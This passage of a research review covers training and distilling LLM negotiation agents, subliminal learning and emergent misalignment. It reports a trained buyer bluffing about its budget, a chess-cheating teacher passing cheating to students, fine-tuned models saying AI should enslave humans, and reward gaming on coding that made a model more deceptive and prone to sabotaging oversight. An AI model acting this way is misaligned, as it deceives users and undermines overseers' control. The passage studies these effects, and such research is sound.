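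Liu and colleagues interpret the last phase as the buyer learning sophisticated persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned to time its concessions better, which would also produce longer talks and more deals. A version that could send only numbers would help distinguish these explanations. When Shah and colleagues tried this in their house sale, the prices hardly changed.

On 128 new products, the trained Qwen buyer earned an average reward of 0.77, up from 0.01 before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort earned 0.40. Both reached a deal about 92% of the time, but the trained buyer earned more because it got better prices, capturing 84% of the available surplus in its deals compared with 44% for GPT-5.4.

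When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.41 and a GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.18. This is good evidence that the training did more than exploit one weak seller. But the trained buyer reached a deal with this seller only 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 against sellers told to beg, insult or refuse nearly every offer. Against the begging seller, it earned 0.70 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.38.

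The trained buyer also learned to bluff. It had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher," although its budget allowed another $26. People bluff too, but nothing in the reward kept the buyer's bluffing near the human rate. The only penalties were for bad formatting and exceeding the budget.

The main evaluation measures rewards, deals, surplus and budget violations, using only language models as sellers. It doesn't measure human-likeness or test how people respond to the buyer. The results may not carry over to people, since in the earlier experiments Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent reached agreement in 94% of negotiations with a simulated partner but 57% with people.

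### Anchoring to another model

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, which may not play like people. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, also used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a form of distillation. They then rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1 and penalized them for moving away from the fine-tuned version. If DeepSeek-R1 bargains differently from people, this penalty helps preserve the difference.

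The two stages had the opposite effects from those in *Deal or No Deal*. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals, while reinforcement learning led to more deals again but lost some of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame this loss on their reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal. Whether training makes an agent soft or stubborn therefore depends on whom it imitates and what it is rewarded for.

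They also ran 15,000 negotiations among five untrained models from 2025. The results suggest that tough bargaining need not reduce the number of deals when both sides are models. OpenAI's o3 captured the largest share of the surplus and reached the most deals, both as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but had the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals of any buyer. When no profitable deal was possible, o3 as a buyer still got sellers to accept a loss in 5% of negotiations, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3.

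Bergemann and colleagues record opening offers, the speed of concessions and the number of rounds in a simulator that uses the same alternating offers as eBay, where economists have studied more than 25 million human negotiations. They use that research mainly to choose and interpret their measures, not as a human baseline for the trained models. Comparing these measures with the human records could show whether training moved the models toward or away from human play, and how many human buyers open at a seventh of the list price, as Liu and colleagues' buyer did.

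## Distilling negotiation strategies from one model into another

Human bargaining records are expensive to collect. Lewis and colleagues paid workers 15 cents for each dialogue about books, hats and balls. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model negotiate with each other 32,000 times for about $31, or a tenth of a cent per negotiation. A smaller student model can then learn from these negotiations through distillation. The student is cheaper to run, and it may bargain better than its teacher if it learns only from the teacher's best negotiations.

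### Probabilities, conversations and scores

A student can learn from the teacher's token probabilities, from its finished conversations, or from scores attached to its moves.

Suppose the teacher has written "I can do $" and gives 75 a probability of 90%, 80 a probability of 9% and 95 a probability of 1%. The finished text usually shows the student only the 75. The probabilities also show that $80 would be a reasonable offer and $95 a very unusual one. Small probabilities have little effect on training, so developers often soften the distribution with a temperature, τ:

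softened *p*(*a*) = *p*(*a*)^(1/τ) / Σ *p*(*b*)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become 70%, 22% and 7%. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, combine this with ordinary imitation:

loss = α × cross-entropy + (1 − α) × KL(softened teacher ‖ softened student)

α balances the two terms. Roy and Singh use this loss to distill a cloud model into one with 500 million parameters, which negotiates insurance and purchases on the user's device. The training data come from simulated negotiations in which the teacher also predicts how the other side would respond to different offers.

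When a student is too small to match its teacher, the direction of the KL divergence affects what it learns. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a two-peaked teacher distribution and a student limited to one peak. Forward KL, as in the loss above, makes the student cover both peaks and the space between them. Backward KL makes it concentrate on one peak. If a teacher asks either $75 or $95 for the bicycle, a student trained with forward KL might ask $85, which the teacher never does, while one trained with backward KL might always ask $95.

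Matching the teacher's probabilities requires white-box access, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as access to those probabilities or to the teacher's hidden states. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 often provide only text (black-box access). In that case, the usual method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, according to *SODA* (2026). The developer can keep only the best responses for training.

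Learning from scores doesn't require access to the teacher's internals either. The developer scores each of the teacher's moves by its outcome or with an LLM judge, then trains the student to be more likely to make high-scoring moves and less likely to make low-scoring ones. The student can learn from the teacher's mistakes as well as its successes. Unlike the reinforcement learning of Liu and colleagues, this method needs no new negotiations during training.

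### Correcting the student's own replies

A student that has learned only from its teacher's negotiations may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each turn, and any mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the negotiation. On average, it would be lost for about 2 turns in a 20-turn negotiation and about 7 in a 40-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of lost turns. If the student could recover at once, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4. Song and Zheng cite the general result that the worst-case harm from imitation errors grows with the square of the length.

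On-policy distillation addresses this by correcting the student's own replies. In a common version, each token the student writes gets a score:

score = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose a student playing the bicycle buyer agrees to $95 at the seller's first request. If the student gave that price a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 2%, the score is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0, and training makes the price less likely. Song and Zheng point out that a negative score doesn't indicate what the student should write instead. The update mostly favours alternatives that are already likely under the student, so a student that almost never offers $70 will hardly learn to. Comparing the full distributions would include that option in the training signal. The teacher's probabilities can also be unreliable after the student makes a mistake that the teacher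 would not make.

These scores need white-box access, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trains a classifier to tell the student's responses from the teacher's and uses it to reward the student. *SODA* collects the student's responses once and contrasts them with the teacher's, which avoids repeatedly updating such a classifier. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives feedback on the student's current responses based on a set of teacher responses to the same prompt. The main experiments on social and negotiation skills have used simpler methods.

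### Copying GPT-4's conversations

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to make Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, perform as well as GPT-4 in role-played social situations. These included negotiation, cooperation and competition, and each character had a private goal, such as persuading a busy friend to join a weekend trip.

For each round of training, GPT-4 generated 100 situations, and copies of GPT-4 role-played each one as ten different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how well each character had achieved its goal. In behaviour cloning, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the highest-rated conversations. In self-reinforcement, Mistral played both characters, and the researchers trained it on the 20% of those conversations that GPT-4 rated highest.

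For the main test, the agents talked to GPT-3.5 in 14 difficult situations. GPT-4 and human annotators rated 28 conversations per agent for how well the agent had achieved its goal:

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, cloning then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| Mistral, cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
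| Mistral, self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 rated the best student almost as highly as its teacher, but people rated it nearly a point lower. GPT-4 had also chosen the training conversations, so the student probably learned in part to produce what GPT-4 rates highly.

The sample is small, though, and in the human ratings neither the student's deficit against GPT-4 (p = 0.21) nor its improvement over untrained Mistral (p = 0.06) is statistically significant. In a larger sample of 140 conversations, GPT-4 rated the student 5.34 and the GPT-4 agent 5.92, so even by GPT-4's ratings the two were less closely matched than they first appeared.

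People also rated how natural and realistic the agents were, a measure of how human they seemed. The best student scored 7.30 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for untrained Mistral and 7.54 for GPT-4. The student may therefore have picked up GPT-4's manner more fully than its ability to achieve goals. Song and Zheng cite earlier evidence that a student can closely imitate its teacher's style and still lag behind it in ability.

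Cloning also did not reliably transfer the teacher's restraint. The researchers studied nine conversations per agent in a situation where a character wanted to injure someone. GPT-4 expressed an intention to go ahead in 44% of them, while the student trained only on GPT-4's conversations did so in all of them and used far more toxic words. After self-reinforcement, the student's rate fell to 44%, matching GPT-4's. The next section covers the opposite problem, in which a student acquires traits that nobody meant to teach it.

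### Writing negotiation theory into the teacher

A student that imitates its teacher can also inherit the teacher's weaknesses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-Ω*, found that when two copies of GPT-4 talked to each other, they made little progress toward their goals after the first few turns. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both sides sticking to their positions. They therefore gave a teacher, Qwen2.5-72B (2024), a procedure based on negotiation theory and trained students on the resulting conversations. The procedure has four steps:

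1. The teacher lists its interests and gives each a weight.
2. It guesses the other side's interests and looks for things that matter a lot to one side and little to the other.
3. Each side makes a first proposal.
4. Each side accepts the other's proposal, revises it or suggests a different one.

A camper who needs food might notice that the other camper keeps mentioning cold nights, and offer firewood in exchange.

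The teacher used the full procedure only for serious conflicts. After six ordinary turns, it began rating its progress after each message. If the ratings were good, it continued as usual, and for minor conflicts it received a prompt to consider the other side's perspective. The students learned from the finished conversations, so they didn't have to work through the steps themselves.

These are GPT-4's ratings of goal achievement in the difficult situations:

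| Agent | Partner: GPT-3.5 | Partner: a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.84 | 3.41 |
| Mistral-7B, *SOTOPIA-π* training | 5.34 | 7.07 |
| Mistral-7B, teacher's ordinary conversations | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Mistral-7B, full procedure in every conversation | 5.96 | 7.24 |
| Mistral-7B, procedure only when needed | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GPT-4 | 5.92 | 6.66 |

Compared with training on the teacher's ordinary conversations, using the procedure when needed raised the score by 1.1 points when the student talked to a copy of itself, but by only 0.3 when it talked to GPT-3.5. This makes sense because a search for mutually beneficial swaps works best when both sides take part. Testing a student only against itself could greatly exaggerate how useful its new strategy is. Using the procedure every time lowered the self-play score across all situations, including easy ones, from 8.27 to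 7.74, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

The students' lead over GPT-4 is less certain than these differences between students, because GPT-4 was the judge and Wang and colleagues had found that it overrates trained students. GPT-4 also still repeated itself less. On a scale where 100 means no repetition within a conversation, it scored 91.5, the Mistral student 79.7 and untrained Mistral 17.3.

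### Learning which emotion to express, and how

Long and colleagues taught a student model to use emotion in bargaining. They separated the choice of emotion from its expression, much as He and colleagues had separated moves from wording. In their main task, a creditor wants a debt paid within days and the debtor asks for months. The other tasks concern the wait for a rescue team or for surgery, and a student's bedtime.

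For each task, copies of Qwen3.5-Plus negotiated 80 training scenarios 100 times each, giving 8,000 negotiations. Before each of the creditor's messages, a program randomly picked one of 28 emotion labels, such as anger, gratitude or fear, and added a three-sentence instruction to the prompt. The debtor stayed neutral, so changes in the results could be traced to the creditor's emotions.

Long and colleagues then scored each negotiation by its offers:

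*R* = Σ *w*(*t*) × (other side's concession − own retreat) + 2 for a deal, or − 2 for no deal

Concessions and retreats are measured as fractions of the initial gap, and the weight *w*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/30 makes early progress count for more. Suppose the creditor wants payment in 10 days and the debtor asks for 160. On turn 3, the debtor comes down to 100 days, which is 0.4 of the gap, and the creditor goes up to 25, which is 0.1. That turn adds 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.27. Qwen3.5-Plus separately rated each of the creditor's messages from 1 to 10 for how well it balanced firmness with realism.

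The next stage was a selector, a small program that learns which emotion to express. It uses a method called implicit Q-learning to estimate *Q*(*s*, *e*), the return to expect after expressing emotion *e* in state *s*. It also estimates *V*(*s*), the return to expect from that state with good choices among those in the records. It then picks emotions with these probabilities:

π(*e* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × (*Q*(*s*, *e*) − *V*(*s*)))

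Within a state, *V* is the same for every emotion, so only differences in *Q* affect the choice. If anger's expected return is 0.5 higher than gratitude's and β is 3, the selector picks anger about 4.5 times as often.

The student, Qwen2.5-7B (2024), learned to express the chosen emotion. Long and colleagues ranked the recorded messages by *r* + *R*/2, where *r* is the judge's rating, and kept the top quarter. They then fine-tuned the student with LoRA to write these messages, given the conversation and the emotion.

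Finally, they refined the student with the judge's ratings. Each message's advantage, *A*, is its rating minus the average for that scenario, divided by the standard deviation. The ratio ρ is the student's current probability of writing the message divided by its probability before refinement. Training maximises the average of:

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*) − 0.04 × KL(student now ‖ student before refinement)

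The student gains by making messages with above-average ratings more likely and those with below-average ratings less likely, but the gain for each message stops once its probability has changed by 20% in that direction. The KL penalty also keeps the student close to what it learned by imitation.

One published example casts doubt on the ratings. A debtor wanted 79 days, and the creditor had already offered 23. The creditor then said it was willing to bridge some of the gap but offered 20 days, which widened it. The judge rated this message well above average, and Long and colleagues describe it as a calibrated concession. Refining the student on such ratings could teach it to present tougher demands as concessions.

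### How much random emotions explain

Long and colleagues tested the agents as creditors against Qwen3.5-Plus in 20 new scenarios. Utility is how far the deal moved from the debtor's opening request toward the creditor's target, as a percentage of the distance between them. It is zero if there is no deal. For example, if the debtor opens at 160 days and the creditor's target is 10, a deal at 40 days has a utility of 80.

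| Creditor | Deals | Average utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, neutral | 50% | 5.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 25% | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, random emotions | 85% | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, selector | 95% | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, selector and imitation | 100% | 69.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 90% | 72.2 | 37.5 |

Random emotions raised the large model's utility by 35.6 points, and the selector added another 23.0, so about 60% of the improvement required no skill in choosing emotions. The neutral model may have been too accommodating, since its deals covered only 10% of the distance on average, and almost any change of tone might have made it less so.

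The agent with random emotions scored 40.6 using the large model, so its score can't fairly be compared with the untrained student's 8.8. A test against DeepSeek-V3 gives a better comparison for the student. In that test, random emotions raised the untrained 7B model's deal rate from 50% to 95%, but its utility only from 27.8 to 32.8, because the deals were worse. With the selector, its utility was 19.4. The selector had learned from the large model's negotiations, and its choices seem to have helped the small model only after that model had learned to express them. Imitation then raised utility to 54.3, and refinement raised it to 68.9.

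The scores vary widely, so most of these differences are uncertain. With 20 scenarios, the full method's average has a standard error of about 8 points. Its lead over the large model with the selector is less than one standard error of the difference, and the selector's lead over random emotions is slightly less than two standard errors. A larger test on 100 new scenarios against DeepSeek-V3 gives better evidence for the method as a whole. The full method scored 65.1, while two versions trained with DPO on the same negotiations scored 47.0 and 53.1.

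It is also unclear how much the judge's ratings matter. Long and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 relabel 4,000 training examples, and it agreed with Qwen's preferences on only 59.3% of pairs. The student trained on the new labels scored 63.5, which was not significantly different from 68.9. The researchers see this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on one judge. But if labels that differ this much produce a similar student, the exact ratings may contribute little.

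The recorded deals may be unreliable. In one published training example, the debtor's last message rejects 45 days and asks for a middle ground, yet the record shows a deal at 10 days. In a test example, the record shows a deal at 24 days, although the debtor never accepts in the printed dialogue. If such errors are common, the utilities are too high, perhaps more so for some agents than others.

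### New partners and new subjects

The student trained on debts did well against two large models it had not been trained against, with a utility of 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, it reached a deal in only 25% of scenarios and scored 13.3. The untrained 7B model scored 18.0 against the same partner without the selector and 62.1 with it. Learning to express the emotions therefore removed nearly all of the selector's benefit with this partner, possibly because the student had learned messages that work on large models. In a separate tournament between trained and untrained agents, no pairing reached a deal more than 15% of the time.

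The students were also tested on each other's tasks. These are their utilities:

| Agent | Debt | Rescue | Surgery | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on debt | 72.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| Student trained on rescue | 57.5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Student trained on surgery | 64.3 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| Student trained on sleep | 56.3 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
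| Qwen3.5-Plus, neutral | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |

On the sleep task, the student trained on debts scored 9.8, less than the untrained small model and far less than the untrained large one. Long and colleagues suggest that students may learn to push numbers in one direction and fail when the goal is reversed. A reversed goal can't explain this result, because a lower number is better for the agent in both the debt and sleep tasks. The same student did better on rescue and surgery, where a higher number is better.

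Every student did well on debts, whatever its training task. Success on the debt task may therefore depend mostly on a general firmness that the untrained models lacked. All four students, including the one trained on rescue, scored lower on rescue than the untrained small model. A student trained on rescue negotiations without emotion labels scored 64.2, so the emotion labels may even have hurt performance.

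### What a test of strategy transfer needs

A high score doesn't prove that a student has learned its teacher's strategy. On the debt task, the neutral teacher scored 5.0 and the student scored 72.2, so the student doesn't bargain the way its teacher normally does. It learned from a selected part of the teacher's behaviour.

To find out what the student has learned, researchers need to measure how it negotiates as well as the outcomes. They could put the teacher, the trained student and the untrained student in the same position many times, such as just after a bicycle seller has refused $70 and asked for $85, and compare how often each one raises its offer, by how much, and how often it threatens to leave. If the strategy has transferred, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the teacher's choices should be much smaller for the trained student than for the untrained one. The divergence between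 two sets of the teacher's own choices would show how close a match is possible.

Researchers should also test the student model with new partners, including weaker models, tougher ones and people. The student models of Wang et al., Zhang et al. and Long et al. were all tested in conversations with other models. Success with simulated partners may not carry over to people, as happened with the toughest agent in Lewis et al. If an LLM judge helped choose the training data, people or a different judge should rate the results.

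Each new domain needs its own baseline. The untrained student scored 40.3 on surgery, so a score of 25 there would not be evidence of partial transfer from debts. To test reversed goals, researchers should keep the subject the same and swap the roles. A student that has learned as a buyer to open far from its limit and concede slowly should be able to do the same as a seller, whereas one that has only learned to name low prices would sell the bicycle for $60. Long and colleagues' tasks change both the subject and the direction of the goal, so they can't show which of these a student has learned.

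With a standard deviation of 37.5, a test would need roughly 220 scenarios per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, though fewer might be enough if the agents tend to do poorly on the same scenarios.

A student model may act like its teacher but choose its moves differently. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) tested this with the campers who divide food, water and firewood. The teacher, based on Llama-3.1-8B (2024), assigns a probability to each of the six possible orders of the other camper's priorities. It then picks the division with the highest total of its own points and the other camper's expected points. The student, from the same family of models, learned to write these probabilities, then an action, then a message.

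Cui and Lin measured the quality of the stated beliefs with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the six probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct order and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Giving every order the same probability scores 0.139. The teacher scored 0.085 and the student 0.114, so the student had learned to report fairly good beliefs. The student's beliefs were also better than uniform guessing on books, hats and balls, a domain it had not been trained on.

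The researchers then replaced the student's stated beliefs with complete certainty about a wrong order, just before it chose its action. This changed its action on 1.8% of 1,054 turns. Only 181 of those turns involved a decision or an offer, but even if all the changes fell on them, the rate would be about 10%. Another student, trained without the beliefs, predicted people's decisions to accept or reject offers slightly better. The student trained with the beliefs seems to have learned the teacher's beliefs and actions separately, without the rule that connects them.

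## Traits that pass to the student unintended

Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach them. Suppose a developer trains a small model on the bicycle negotiations that an LLM judge rated highest. If the teacher flatters every seller, the student will probably do the same. If the judge rates long messages higher, the selected negotiations will contain more of them, and the student will learn to write at length. A student can even acquire a teacher's preferences when no reader could find them in the training text.

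### Habits in the examples

Students also learn from what their training examples leave out. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never declined a request. The model then played a game in which one agent holds $100 and is told to keep as much as possible, while another asks for money. As the holder, the original model gave away 12% of the money and the fine-tuned model gave away 84%. Fine-tuning raised the average gift on the first turn from $4.71 to $29.78.

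A developer who tested this model only as a persuader would miss the problem. A standard benchmark of harmful requests wouldn't detect it either, because asking for a donation isn't harmful.

Sadab and colleagues also distilled two holders that never lost into a student with 4 billion parameters, which cut the share it gave away from 95% to 1%. But a holder can play this game perfectly by refusing everything, so the student may have learned little more than to refuse.

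### Preferences of the judge

Human raters tend to favour agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training on their judgements may be why some models concede too early, but doesn't test this.

There is better evidence that selecting examples can pass on a trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers. A model receives an instruction *s*, and each pair of answers to a prompt *p* gets a score:

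*w* = ln(π(preferred | *p*, *s*) / π(rejected | *p*, *s*)) − ln(π(preferred | *p*) / π(rejected | *p*))

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Suppose the instruction is to bargain ruthlessly. If the preferred answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the instruction and six times as probable with it, *w* is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.10. A student trained with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait the instruction describes, even though the model that selected the pairs wrote none of the text.

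That selection was deliberate, and an ordinary LLM judge doesn't choose examples this way. Long and colleagues' student scored about the same after a second judge relabelled its data, but they compared only the deals it made, so the result doesn't show whether its habits changed. It is therefore still unclear how much an ordinary judge passes its own traits to a negotiating student.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

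Cloud and colleagues discovered the strangest route in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. They called it subliminal learning. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to have a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
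4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences. It starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Code and written reasoning can also carry traits, including misaligned behaviour.

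Two of the original controls help rule out simple explanations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the signal. The numbers therefore don't seem to be a code for "owl" that any model could read. The preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how such traits pass to the student. They found that telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the effect of adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. The vector makes the teacher favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector, so it favours cats too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while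 it wrote, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction did not learn the vector.

### The theorem about a small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student starting from the same weights as its teacher tends to become more like it, no matter what the training data is about. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a simplified form of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

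Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

δ = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The overlap between the two changes is:

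Δ · δ = η |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever their outputs differ. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step will also increase its preference for owls, or at least not reduce it.

Consider a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its output on number prompts is 2*a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. The teacher's *a* rises by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.2. With a learning rate η of 0.1, one training step toward this output raises the student's *a* by 0.04 and *b* by 0.02. The student gains 40% of the teacher's extra liking for owls from the number prompts alone. In another model, liking for owls might depend on −*a*, and the same step would reduce it.

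The proof covers only a single small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

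At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with the one that would have best improved its digit recognition. The two updates pointed in slightly the same direction on 78% of steps, although their average cosine similarity was only 0.008. When the researchers removed this overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student had therefore learned to read digits from this small overlap, accumulated over many steps.

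### When the effect crosses between models

Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it can happen without one. They used small open models, including versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. Each teacher had a favourite animal and wrote numbers for students to learn from, while control students learned from numbers written by the same model without the preference. The table gives the share of students who preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical rise in those students' probability of naming it.

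| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

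When the teacher and student came from different model families, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. The effect was usually small, but the largest rise was 18.9 points. These students came from a search over many training settings, so these results don't show how often transfer would happen in ordinary use.

The training method also affects transfer. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. This corrected the conclusion of Nief and colleagues that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, which they had drawn because it peaked at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, after training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time,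 and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. More data also strengthened transfer, as did penalties that kept the weights near their starting values. Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer, since Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia.

Scrambling the data doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and Pythia students still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as they did from the original numbers, while OLMo students acquired 5–36%.

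### Skills and cheating

A liking for owls is much simpler than a negotiation strategy. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits, using teachers and students that started from the same model. One teacher had learned to count letters in a phrase. A student trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions raised its counting score from 27% to 44%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 27%.

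Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. The experiment closest to strategy used a teacher that cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been steered to cheat. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities as well as the numbers.

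Nobody appears to have tested whether a student model can pick up a negotiation strategy from unrelated text. General firmness might transfer fairly easily, because a single steering vector could plausibly produce it. A rule such as "concede only after the seller does" depends on the state of the conversation and is more like the French rule, which the student only partly learned.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

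Unlike the harmless-looking data in subliminal learning, the training data in emergent misalignment are visibly bad, but the damage spreads far beyond their subject. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from 0%, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026). Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

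Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI soon found the effect in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect on o3-mini.

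The OpenAI team traced the change to features in the model's activations that represent unsavoury characters. Strengthening one of these features, a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misconduct in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that such training also amplifies features for deception and manipulation.

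Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the fine-tuned model adopts an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer it was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment on average, whereas an evil character would presumably behave badly whatever the format of its training.

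### What deceptive bargaining might teach

These explanations lead to different predictions for a student trained to bluff and mislead. If the training strengthens general features for deception, the student may become dishonest on unrelated subjects. If closeness to the training data matters most, the harm should be greatest in similar tasks, such as writing a sales listing, and smaller in unrelated ones, such as debugging code. Under either explanation, training on bluffing may do less damage than training on bad advice, because bluffing is a familiar part of bargaining and serves the model's user, whereas bad medical advice harms the user.

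No published study appears to test whether dishonesty learned in bargaining or sales training spreads to other tasks, such as answering medical questions. The nearest studies measure dishonesty only within the trained task. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found in *Used Car Salesbots?* that reinforcement learning for profit made bargaining agents stronger but less honest. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training for sales success raised simulated sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

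Another OpenAI experiment may be a better guide. Training that led a model to game the scoring of real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A bargaining student might similarly become less trustworthy without becoming broadly misaligned.

### Checks for unintended transfer

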